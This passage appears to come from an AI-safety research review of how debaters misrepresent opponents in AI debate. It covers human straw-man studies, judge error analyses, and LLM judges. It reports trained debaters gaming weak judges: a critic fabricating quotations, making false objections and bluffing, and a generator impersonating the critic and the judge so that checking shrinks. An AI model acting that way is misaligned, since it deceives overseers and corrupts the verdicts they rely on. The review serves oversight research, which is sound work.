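Younis's explanation is that people can judge a speaker's fairness separately from the strength of the speaker's case. The case for the second charity was the same in every version, so readers had no reason to change where they thought the money should go. That is a sensible way to choose a charity, but in an AI debate it would mean that a judge could think less of B for distorting A's words and still give B the win.

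However, trust may matter more in AI debate than it did in Younis's experiments. His participants already had the facts about both charities, while a debate judge often has to take some facts on trust. Younis suggests that lost trust could damage a speaker's later arguments if those depend on the speaker's credibility. He couldn't test this because his exchanges ended after the second speaker's reply. Different people also took part in each experiment, so the results can't show whether the readers who lost trust in a speaker were harder to persuade.

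The main experiments didn't measure whether participants noticed the distortion. Younis left out that question on purpose, because asking it might have made people read differently or guess what he was testing. The averages may therefore hide two opposite effects, with readers who missed the distortion moving towards the speaker and those who noticed it moving away. The sizes of these two effects matter most for the payoff model, but the experiments give only their combined result.

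### Why hearers miss a straw man

Oswald and Lewiński try to explain why reasonable people accept straw men. They start from the idea that people tend to believe what others tell them unless something gives them a reason to doubt it. Checking everything would take too much effort, so people use heuristics, quick mental shortcuts that are usually good enough. In this account, someone who misses a straw man has relied on a shortcut when they needed to know what the opponent originally said, rather than made a mistake in logic.

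Oswald and Lewiński draw on work by Dan Sperber and colleagues about "epistemic vigilance", the largely unconscious checks that protect people from being misled. People check whether the speaker seems honest and competent and whether the message is consistent, and a fallacy works by appearing to pass both checks.

A straw man could easily pass the second check. If A argues that a drug works in older patients, then "A says this drug works" contains no contradiction and fits with everything the judge knows about A's side. The judge can spot the problem only by comparing the sentence with A's actual words. The first check should work better in AI debate than in ordinary conversation, because a judge who knows that one debater must be defending a wrong answer has good reason not to trust either completely.

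If shortcuts are to blame, people should catch more straw men when they take their time. The finding about distant elections fits this, but Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, found that time isn't always enough. They showed 30 pairs of political arguments to 20 left-leaning volunteers with a strong interest in politics. In 20 pairs, the second argument was a straw man that changed the scope of the first. For example, one speaker called for more help for refugees fleeing war and persecution, and the other objected to letting "anyone and everyone" into the country without background checks.

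Participants rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, with no time limit. An interviewer then went through the pairs with them and asked why they had given each score. Although they had read every pair twice by this point, they mentioned the distortion in fewer than half of the cases.

Seremeta and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that careful thought exposes fallacies. But they didn't measure how often hurried readers identify a straw man, so careful readers might still do better than hurried ones. Some participants may also have noticed a distortion without mentioning it, since the interviewer never asked about distortions directly. In the rating task, straw men scored 0.85 points lower than other replies, which suggests that participants sensed something was wrong more often than they could say what it was.

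A debate judge in that position might mark B down slightly without being able to explain why. The penalty would deter misrepresentation somewhat, but it would be hard to tell apart from one given because the judge disliked B's argument.

### Judges who already lean one way

The participants' politics affected their ratings much more than the straw men did, although Seremeta and colleagues had told them to ignore their own views and rate only the quality of the reasons. Left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, over four times the penalty for a straw man. Left-wing replies with a straw man averaged 6.01, while right-wing replies without one averaged 3.12.

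In the interviews, people were not significantly quicker to spot a straw man when they disagreed with the speaker, but with only 20 participants the experiment could have missed a large difference. All of them were on the left, so the results may not apply to other people.

Judges in AI debates can begin with a preference, even though most of the questions are less likely to stir up political loyalties and a judge may have no opinion about a science fiction story they haven't read. Many of the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment started out favouring the wrong answer. Such judges may be less critical of a dishonest debater's distortion because it supports what they already believe. Researchers could test this by recording judges' initial probabilities and comparing how often they object to distortions from each side.

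### Clipped quotations and what readers remember

The distortions in the French, charity and political dialogues were paraphrases. Oswald and Lewiński count selective quotation and quotation out of context as other ways to build a straw man, and their explanation should apply to these too. A clipped quotation may be harder to catch than a paraphrase, because the French readers were more accepting of a straw man that stayed close to what the speaker had explicitly said, and a clipped quotation uses the speaker's own words. When B quotes A as writing that "the trial found no effect", the judge may recognise the phrase from A's speech and not check its context.

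This is a guess based on an experiment about something else. Quotation marks could have the opposite effect if they encourage the judge to find the original sentence. They also make checking easier, because the judge knows exactly which words to look for.

The experiments by Younis, Schumann and Seremeta can't show whether a false impression lasts after someone restores the missing context, because nobody corrected the distortions. The nearest evidence comes from a memory task that Seremeta and colleagues ran before the ratings. Participants saw the first argument for 7.2 seconds and the reply for 7.5 seconds. For the pairs with straw men, they then answered a yes-or-no question about what the first speaker had claimed, worded with either the original scope of the claim or the distorted one.

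Across the whole task, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high when the question represented the argument accurately. This could be because the straw man had replaced the original claim in some people's memories, but the result doesn't settle that. People may also find it easier to confirm a true statement than to reject a false one, and the comparison included pairs without a straw man. Seremeta and colleagues concluded that straw men didn't affect how participants remembered the arguments.

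A debate judge who misremembers what A said can correct the mistake by rereading the transcript. The mistake can still lead to a wrong verdict if the judge feels sure of the memory and doesn't check.

### From short exchanges to AI debates

In all the dialogues described here, the distortion came immediately after the statement it distorted, so readers could compare the two within seconds. Debate judges reading longer, more technical transcripts would probably catch fewer distortions than these readers did.

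Other differences work in the judge's favour. The judge has to decide which debater is right, which is a better reason to read closely than a small payment for filling in a survey. The misrepresented debater can often object, whereas Barbara never got to tell Alexandre that she wasn't talking only about money. These experiments don't show whether such advantages make up for a longer and more difficult transcript.

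Ratings are also a poor substitute for verdicts. A drop of 0.35 points in trustworthiness doesn't correspond to a fixed number of lost debates. Younis's question about the donation is closer to a verdict, and the penalty for misrepresentation disappeared on that question. But a choice between charities depends partly on the reader's values, and neither charity is the wrong answer. Distortion might count more heavily against a speaker in an AI debate, where the judge is looking for signs that one side is wrong.

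Training can also respond to effects too small for these experiments to detect. The third experiment collected 1,200 choices between charities from 200 people who each read six exchanges. If a distortion raised a debater's chance of winning by one percentage point, an experiment of that size would be very unlikely to detect the effect, but a training process that runs many more debates could still reward the distortion. A finding of no significant effect is therefore less reassuring about a trained debater than about a person having a single argument.

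The researchers' choice of distortions may make the largest difference. Younis used his preliminary test to make sure that readers saw the misrepresentations as inaccurate, because he wanted to know what people think of a speaker who misrepresents someone. He therefore studied distortions people can recognise. A debater trained to win would benefit most from distortions that readers don't recognise, which such a test would exclude.

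In the payoff model, a debater could gain by distorting only when the judge was likely to miss it. It could also choose the kinds of distortion that judges tend to miss. The French experiments suggest that it might start by targeting a reason instead of the main answer, staying close to the opponent's wording and leaving out the "since". It could find these habits without knowing any linguistics, as long as judges rewarded them.

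## What judges of debates notice and miss

Nobody has yet measured how often judges notice a debater misreporting the opponent, though researchers have measured how often judges reach the right answer, and some have looked into why they fail. The evidence therefore has to come from transcripts and from figures that researchers collected for other reasons.

### Where judges of human debates went wrong

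The main early evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judges answered 84% of questions correctly after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. Nineteen people took part in 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions had a doubtful official answer. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story, so judges depended heavily on what the debaters told them.

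The researchers then read every wrongly judged debate and consultancy and labelled what had gone wrong. One case could have several labels.

| What went wrong | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
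| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge went by the honest debater's superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | 4% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

The percentages for debates fit a total of 24 judgments, so judges missed a clear argument in nine of them (38%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 57%.

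No label covers misrepresenting the opponent. After each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how accurately each side had represented the story and how well it had answered the other side's arguments, but not how accurately it had represented the other side. Some distortions may therefore have been recorded under other labels. A judge who missed a clear argument may have relied on the opponent's weak version of it, and a debater who attacks a straw man hasn't responded to the real argument. Distortion may also have played no part in any of these mistakes.

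Misrepresentation can hardly explain the wrong verdicts in the six debates that ended after one round, because neither debater had yet seen anything from the other to distort. In a debate about the story "The Avenger", for example, the judge read the two openings, assigned 70% probability to the wrong answer and ended the debate. A false report of the opponent's words could therefore have mattered in at most 18 of the wrong verdicts.

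The researchers analyzed judges' errors and didn't label the 130 debates that judges got right, so they would have missed any misquotes of the opponent in those debates.

### Distortions in the transcripts

Michael and colleagues published some of their transcripts in full, including five human debates picked at random. In two of those five, a debater gives a false account of the opponent's case. The researchers don't discuss either remark, and both could be careless mistakes.

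In one debate, the question was what gave a character called Starre the right to claim an asteroid. The honest debater opened with a line from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine: asteroids "up to a certain size belong to whoever happens to be on them". When the judge asked the dishonest debater to respond to this line, the debater replied that the opponent "can't provide any quotes that indicate the relevance of its size". The judge had just read such a quotation, and went from 85% to 91% confidence in the right answer. But the judge's next comment only asked the dishonest debater to support claims about the story, and didn't mention the false claim about the opponent.

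The other distortion came from the honest side, which was arguing that a people called the Uxen lived on only one planet. A new debater took over that side after the first round and said that both sides "agree the Uxen all live on one planet". The opponent had discussed who lived on that planet but hadn't agreed that all the Uxen did. Instead of objecting, the opponent asked the judge for a vote "because it would make me happy". The judge put 99% on the right answer and complained about the emojis.

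One of the other transcripts, which the researchers chose to illustrate particular points, contains an altered quotation. The question asked for the specialties of two doctors, Red and Green, and the official answer was "Unknown". The debater who had to defend "Blood, Brain" admitted that the story supported neither answer and tried to work out what the question writer had been thinking. To introduce a possible reason, the debater asked, "Why would the question writer think Green = Brain?" The opponent slightly misquoted the debater's question and called the passage a contradiction, as if the debater had doubted the answer and then defended it. The judge settled on "Unknown" at 60%, citing the lack of evidence for the alternative, and did not mention the misquotation.

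Judges can find it hard to separate distortion from everything else in a debate, as two wrong verdicts show. In the first, the judge had to decide whether an official in a story, Perat, manipulated a woman called Evelyn or trusted her because she had fooled him. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence about Perat keeping his telepathic probe on her mind. The honest debater quoted the words that came next, which say that it was "not too difficult to elude the probe". The judge noticed that the dishonest debater never answered this, but still ruled in that debater's favor.

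The honest debater, however, had also claimed that another woman shot Evelyn's father, which Michael and colleagues say was a deliberate lie. The debaters spent much of the debate arguing over who fired the gun, and the judge finally assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer because the honest debater couldn't show that a second woman was at the scene.

In the last round, the dishonest debater also falsely claimed that the opponent had described only Evelyn's intentions, without showing that Perat trusted her. The honest debater's opening had quoted the story's statement that Perat "had accepted her at her own face value". But the judge had already doubted that this amounted to trust, and had later written that the honest debater offered no evidence of it, so the dishonest debater was repeating the judge's verdict. Judges in this experiment commented after every round, and debaters learned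 from these comments both what they needed to address and which misreadings of the opponent the judge would accept.

In the second wrong verdict, the judge decided that the honest debater was a liar. This debate, another of the five random ones, was about the meaning of the title "Jupiter's Joke". The honest debater said that some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter. The opponent quoted a passage placing them on Mars and told the judge that the honest debater had "lied". The honest debater admitted having read the story too quickly and pointed out that the location made little difference to the answer. The judge moved towards the honest debater, from 35% to 50%, but asked for an explanation of "the lie". The honest debater admitted the mistake again. The judge then gave the wrong answer 90%, writing that this was the second time the debater had been "caught in a flat-out lie" and that this alone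 justified the vote.

The honest debater had said something false. The opponent was right to correct it but unfairly called it a lie, and the judge adopted the word. The honest debater conceded the mistake in two speeches, so the judge may have counted it twice. The opponent had also cut a quotation short. It gave an alien queen's reaction as "An earthman?", but in the story the reaction continues with "Like Pard Hoskins?", which suggests that she was angry about one particular man. The honest debater pointed this out. In the final comment, the judge complained in general that quotations seemed out of context, but penalised only the honest debater.

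Judges tended to vote strongly against a debater whom the opponent had caught in an obvious lie, even though Michael and colleagues had asked them only which answer the question writer had marked as correct. This should help to deter false claims about the story. It is unclear whether judges are as severe about false claims concerning the opponent, since they didn't remark on the ones in the debates about the asteroid, the Uxen and the two doctors. If judges are ready to punish lying, debaters also have a reason to describe an opponent's honest mistake as a lie, which is the problem of false complaints in the payoff model.

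Judges also misreport debaters by accident. In a debate about a spy who sold weapons to two Cubans, the judge told the honest debater that none of the evidence so far had mentioned arms. The debater pointed to the words "a cache of small arms" in the first speech. The judge apologised, adding "not sure where I was mentally last week", and raised the probability they assigned to the right answer from 30% to 60%. Participants could take their turns whenever they liked, so a judge might be comparing a reply with a speech read days earlier. If a debater had distorted that speech in the meantime, there is a good chance the judge would not have noticed.

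The experiment also included 87 debates between copies of GPT-4, with human judges who were right 78% of the time, about the same as after consultancies with GPT-4 (80%). On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave GPT-4 1.6 and human debaters 2.5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments. GPT-4 often just repeated its own quotations. A debater that barely mentions the opponent has few chances to misrepresent them, so these debates are weak evidence about stronger models that argue back.

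### What rhetoric did to 369 verdicts

Liu and colleagues had many more judges and controlled what they read. The rewritten speeches described earlier moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The 68 debates covered four detective stories. In each debate, the two sides recounted the case, made their accusations and then gave rebuttals. Judges read only the debate and earned $4.50, plus $0.50 if they picked the side accusing the real culprit.

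The 8.6 points are an average over the two speaking positions, which had quite different results. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's side was manipulated, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's was. Half of that gap is 8.6 points. In the four debates without manipulation, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with those debates, manipulation gave the first speaker no advantage, while the second speaker's share rose from 29.2% to 50.3%.

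The second speaker also had the last word, but the experiment can't show whether manipulation works best when nobody can answer it, because nobody answered the first speaker's manipulation either. A first speaker who was already well ahead may have had less to gain. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the comparison with them is rough.

The 7.1-point shift for fallacies wasn't statistically significant on its own, and straw men were only one of the seven kinds of fallacy. Under the instructions, a straw man had to be a simplified or exaggerated version of the opponent's position that would still "sound plausibly related to the original argument". In the courtroom example, the defence argues that one timestamp is uncertain, and the prosecutor replies that the defence wants the jury to ignore every electronic record.

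That is a good example of a straw man, but the experiment doesn't provide an estimate of how straw men affect judges. Seventy-six people judged debates with fallacies, and the published figures don't break the results down by fallacy. If the seven fallacies were evenly distributed, about 11 people would have read a straw man. A percentage based on 11 verdicts has a margin of error of around 30 points either way. In the combined results, a strong effect from one fallacy could also hide the lack of effect from another.

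The way the debates were written leaves further doubt. When a model wrote its side's main argument, it was instructed not to answer the other side or invent a claim for it, so a straw man could appear only in the rebuttal. Even there, the model replied to a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation instead of the opponent's actual sentences, so it could not really clip or alter a quotation.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before any person read them. A language model scored both sides for qualities such as clarity, responsiveness and fair conduct, and each side needed at least 27 points out of 30. A straw man obvious enough to look unfair could have failed this test. Each rewritten debate also had to sway at least one of six language models. In one story, about a stolen school trophy, five of the six models identified the culprit in the unaltered debate. With fallacies on the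 other side, three did so in one version and two in another.

The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation that had already worked on a model. A typical rewritten speech would have had a smaller effect if people and models fall for similar things. If they don't, the screening may have removed speeches that would have fooled people but not models. Participants never saw the rejected debates, so the size of either effect is unknown. The screened set may be more relevant to oversight, since a debater trying to win has good reason to keep the arguments that work.

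### Judges who noticed something wrong

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. The researchers defined bias as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge, and explained that merely arguing for a suspect didn't count.

| Manipulation | Judges | Noticed bias | Named the right side | Named the right kind |
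|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 48.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Early information dominates | 74 | 56.8% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Jargon | 75 | 49.3% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Wordiness | 72 | 61.1% | 34.7% | 20.8% |

Almost half the judges of unaltered debates reported bias that the researchers hadn't put there. Adding fallacies raised that share by only five percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The d′ ("d-prime") statistic from signal detection theory measures how well judges distinguish altered debates from unaltered ones. It is the z-score of the correct detection rate minus the z-score of the false alarm rate. A judge who can't tell the difference scores 0, and one who reports bias in 84% of altered debates and 16% of unaltered ones scores about 2. For fallacies, the figures in the table give a d′ of about 0.13.

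That is close to guessing, but the question was so broad that a judge could answer "yes" because of ordinary partisanship, which every debate contains. The low figures for how often judges named the right kind of manipulation are even less informative, because the questionnaire described fallacies as "one selected reasoning shortcut" that forms a recurring pattern. A judge who clearly saw a debater exaggerate the opponent's claim might not have recognised it in that description.

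The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. It is just as plausible that the vote influenced the answer, since participants named the manipulated side after voting, and someone who has just rejected a side is more likely to call it the biased one.

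Noticing the manipulation didn't make judges more accurate, either. Judges who correctly named the manipulated side identified the culprit 52.3% of the time, and the others 51.2%. This is what one would expect if judges discounted the manipulated side, because that side accused the real culprit in half of the debates. Marking down a debater for bad behaviour makes judges more accurate only when debaters who behave badly are wrong more often.

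About two thirds of participants also explained their verdicts in writing. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 19 mentioned a flaw in someone's reasoning, and nine of them (47%) sided with the manipulated debater. Among the 162 who mentioned neither bias nor a flaw, 104 (64%) sided with that debater. The difference of 17 points has a margin of error of about 24 points. Thirteen others referred to bias directly, and eight sided with the manipulated debater, about the same proportion as among people who mentioned neither.

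Judges who based their decision on an inconsistency did best. Two of these eight judges (25%) chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the 188 other judges (63%), and four of the eight could say afterwards which side had been manipulated. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that paying attention to a debate's logic protects judges. But eight people is a very small sample, and the researchers compared many groups, so one was likely to stand out by chance.

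The inconsistencies also differed from misquotations, because the label covered contradictions in a story or in someone's testimony. Every judge who received it had read about the same case, in which a quarterback is missing and his mother says he left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but his friends have seen it in his school locker. To notice this contradiction, a judge has to compare a suspect's statement with the evidence. Noticing a straw man takes a similar skill, comparing one debater's speech with the other's, but these judges hadn't shown that they could do it.

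Participants who said they were familiar with the kind of manipulation in their debate followed the manipulated side as often as other participants did. Participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Michael and colleagues' judges did much better, but when they were at least 95% sure, they were still right only 88% of the time. A judge's confidence is therefore no substitute for checking what the debaters said.

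### Language models as judges

Developers would usually need a language model as the judge, since training requires far more verdicts than people can supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and abstract puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy acted as a critic who was free to agree. The judge decided whether the answer was correct.

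The researchers compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its answer with no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed samples of the judges' responses to see whether the judges had worked through the problem themselves or merely summarised what the others had written.

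| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
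| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the last two, the changes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. They weighed and reported the critic's claims when they could have tested them against the answer.

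A judge that summarises speeches instead of checking them would be easy to mislead about an opponent. Suppose a critic writes that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, but the program has a line that handles empty lists. The judge can find the error by reading the program, without any outside knowledge. If it only summarises the critic's speech, it will repeat the error.

However, the figures for checking cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges checked before a wrong verdict, where an unexamined false claim does the most harm. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were also no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so even a diligent judge would have gained little by listening to them. Five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more.

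The critics seldom made up objections, although they did so more often on programming, the task that both of the less careful judges worked on. Their usual mistake was to approve a wrong answer. The researchers had not trained these critics to win debates, and critics trained to win may behave differently.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening speeches agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. This shows that rebuttals add little when the critic is mostly honest. The experiment was a poor test of whether debaters gain by correcting a critic's misdescription, because it gave them little to correct. If critics invent an objection to 1% of the 120 puzzles, a perfect rebuttal would correct about one verdict, too few for a comparison of this size to detect.

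Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, but that weaker language models didn't correct their judgments in the same way. A judge can become more accurate by learning facts from the honest debater while missing every misquotation on both sides, so this result doesn't show that people are better at detecting distortions. The judges in the debates about the Uxen and the two doctors reached the official answer without mentioning the distortions. The judge in the debate about Perat noticed an unanswered point about a clipped quotation but still chose the wrong answer.

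Models might be better than people at noticing misrepresentation, because they can compare two passages word by word without getting tired or relying on a week-old memory of the first. But they might also take a debater's paraphrase on trust, as the two weakest pairings did with criticism. The published accuracy figures are consistent with both possibilities.

### What a direct test would need

To measure how well judges detect misrepresentation, researchers would have to know which statements about the opponent are false, and the simplest way to know is to write the statements themselves. They could take real debate transcripts and prepare two versions of one reply, one in which the debater restates the opponent's argument faithfully before answering it and one in which the debater distorts it. Everything else would stay the same, including the length of the restatement and the evidence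 about the question. Each judge would see one version.

A test of judges needs faithful restatements as much as distorted ones, because a suspicious judge will object to both. Suppose one judge flags 60% of distortions and 50% of faithful restatements, and another flags 45% and 5%. The first catches more distortions but is worse at telling them from faithful restatements, with a d′ of 0.25 against 1.52 for the second.

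This difference also affects debaters' incentives. In the payoff model, a debater wins 40% of the time with a faithful reply that the judge accepts, 60% with a distortion that the judge misses, and 10% whenever the judge believes there was a distortion. With the first judge, distorting wins 30% of the time and replying faithfully wins 25%, so the debater does better by distorting. With the second, distorting wins 37.5% and replying faithfully wins 38.5%. The second judge deters distortion despite catching less of it, so an experiment that reported only the detection rate would rank the judges in the wrong order.

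Researchers would also need to distinguish whether judges notice a distortion from whether they give it weight. They could record the judge's probabilities before and after the reply, along with any unprompted comments. They could then ask a different group of judges directly whether each restatement is accurate and, if not, which words are wrong. Using a separate group avoids the problem that deterred Younis from including such a question. If the second group spots most distortions but the first group's verdicts don't change, the problem is how judges weigh distortions, and training them to spot more won't help much.

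The distortions in the test should include straw men, weak men, and clipped or fabricated quotations, since a judge may notice one kind and miss another. Both the honest and the dishonest debater should commit them. Otherwise judges could learn that whoever distorts is wrong, and would look more accurate than they are. Some distortions should come right after the original statement and others several rounds later, and the opponent should complain about only some of them. The test should also include false complaints about faithful restatements, given what happened in the debate about Jupiter.

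To decide what counts as a distortion, experts on the subject could independently rate how misleading each restatement of an opponent's argument is, without knowing which debater is right. A test of judges shouldn't include only obvious distortions, since a skilled debater would avoid those. It could also include borderline cases, along with their ratings.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Estimating a detection rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 385 independent judgments for each kind of distortion, and the same number again for the faithful versions. Researchers would need even more data to measure the effect on verdicts, nearly 1,600 verdicts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in how often a debater wins, starting from about 50%. That is affordable with language models as judges but expensive with people. People also become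 more alert after the first few distortions, so distortions should be rare among the restatements each person reads, which further raises the number of people needed.

Planted distortions can't show how often debaters produce them unprompted. To study that, researchers could use existing debates, such as those Michael and colleagues released as a dataset. Reviewers could mark every statement one debater makes about the other, both in the 130 debates with correct verdicts and in the 24 without, then check what the judge wrote next.

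## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were not trained on the judge's verdicts, so they were not rewarded for making up objections. In debate training, each verdict makes the winning behaviour more likely. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters this way and provide the most direct evidence of how it can affect the way debaters represent an opponent's words.

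### How a false claim earns a reward

The team used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, and reasoned in private before writing each part. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The generator's reward, r, was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's was 1 − r.

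The researchers use the correct answers only to measure the results, so the reward depends entirely on the judge. Training never changes the judge, so it can't learn from having been fooled.

To train the critic, the system samples several critiques of each solution and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a solution is correct. A critique that admits this scores zero if all eight votes go to the generator. Another critique falsely claims that the generator wrote "n must be even", and three votes switch to the critic. That critique scores 0.375, so the model becomes more likely to write others like it. Even a lie that fools the judge only one time in eight scores 0.125 on average, which is still more than the honest critique scores.

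The critic receives no extra penalty for being caught distorting the generator's solution. The judge is instructed to decide only whether the generator's answer is right, and the critic otherwise loses reward only for writing too much or getting the format wrong. In the payoff model, a critic facing a correct solution does as badly by being honest as by being caught, so distortion raises its expected reward unless the judge catches every case. But when the solution is wrong, a critic that explains the real error may win most of the votes, and could lose them by bluffing.

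However, the model solved most of the problems, from a little under two thirds at the start of training to about three quarters at its best. At that peak, an honest critic facing a perfect judge would earn 0.25 on average. A critic that could also swing one vote in eight against correct solutions would earn about 0.34. As the generator improves, the critic has fewer real errors to report and can gain more by inventing errors in correct solutions.

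Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this. In most runs, the prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another prompt told the critic to present the strongest case against the solution and never suggest it was correct. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up with the same nitpicking style under both prompts.

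### What happened without a critic

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the generator alone on the same judge's votes. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points).

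The researchers also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a correlation that is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. This stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on a task with no answer key. They need a method that still works if they train for too long.

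The comparison has some weaknesses. It combines three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve solutions, so some of the delay in the judge's decline may come from slower learning.

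In these runs, the generator's prompt included a warning that an opponent called Bob would examine its work, but Bob never spoke. The generator learned to make up comments from both Bob and the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one published example, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, and the solver has to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator answers 128, which is wrong because it assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The generator then writes a comment in Bob's name that approves each step and concludes, "Bob can't find flaws." It also writes a comment in the judge's name praising the logic, and the real judge accepts the answer.

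During these runs, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. The generator had learned to write solutions that led the judge to check less. In the payoff model, this means a judge's detection rate can fall during training even though the judge stays the same.

The impersonations did not appear late in training with a real critic. That may be because an invented endorsement from Bob is less convincing when the real Bob then objects, but the researchers did not establish the reason.

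They also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues warned about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. They matched generators and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other and found no clear sign of the cycle. Since they compared only nearby stages, they could have missed a slower one.

### How the critic behaved with the standard judge

With the standard judge, the critic mostly pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped or left unjustified, or objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The judge found the criticisms of missing steps convincing, while the objections about ambiguity sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

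One of the five transcripts that Kenton and colleagues published shows the critic at its best. A solution placed the minimum of an expression at a value that the variables could never reach. The critic explained this error in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the generator.

In another, the critic misrepresents a correct solution. The problem asks when three expressions form a geometric sequence, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by the same number. The generator used an equation that it said held if the first term wasn't zero. It said it would check the zero case separately, then did so and correctly ruled it out. The critic called this reasoning "contradictory" and said the generator had failed to prove its two answers were the only ones.

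This resembles the straw men discussed earlier, because the critic describes a careful argument as a confused one and then attacks the confusion. The judge reread the solution, followed the algebra, and concluded that the critic had misunderstood it. This single vote, from a transcript the researchers chose to illustrate a failed bluff, shows that a language model can catch a distortion by rereading the original, but not how often the judge would do so.

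### Invented quotations

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself, so it had to rely more on what the debaters told it.

Against this easily swayed judge, the critic relied mainly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". It routinely made up direct quotations. It also falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Almost all of its valid criticisms pointed out copying errors in the generator's work.

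The judge had access to the solution, but with no room to reason, it may not have been able to look for the quoted words. An automatic quotation check wouldn't have this limitation.

The evidence for the fabrications is only a short description. Kenton and colleagues identified the critic's habits through what they call a partially automated qualitative analysis. They give a frequency for impersonation but not for invented quotations, and none of the five transcripts contains an invented quotation. "Routinely" could mean a tenth of critiques or nearly all of them, and readers can't tell whether the critic made up whole sentences or altered real ones.

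Even so, when the judge was weakened, its reliability and the generator's accuracy both held up better with this critic than without one. Some of the critic's attacks must have been informative, or at least more damaging to wrong solutions than to right ones.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. When the system is in use, they plan to keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the method can work properly even if the critic lies, because a good solution should withstand any attack. They admit that the critic fell short of this ideal, demanding that the judge reject solutions for their supposedly "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaws.

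That is a reasonable defence if the only goal is better answers to mathematics problems. But the same model plays both parts, so it keeps what it learned from writing the critic's speeches even after they are discarded. The post warns that a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might come to believe more generally that the ends justify the means. If so, rewarding it for fabricated quotations could carry the same risk. The researchers did not test whether their model became more likely to invent quotations elsewhere.

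The defence also doesn't help anyone who wants to read the debate. An engineer deciding whether to trust a solution might want to know the best objection to it, and this critic would often give them a fake one.

### When the prompt asks for lies

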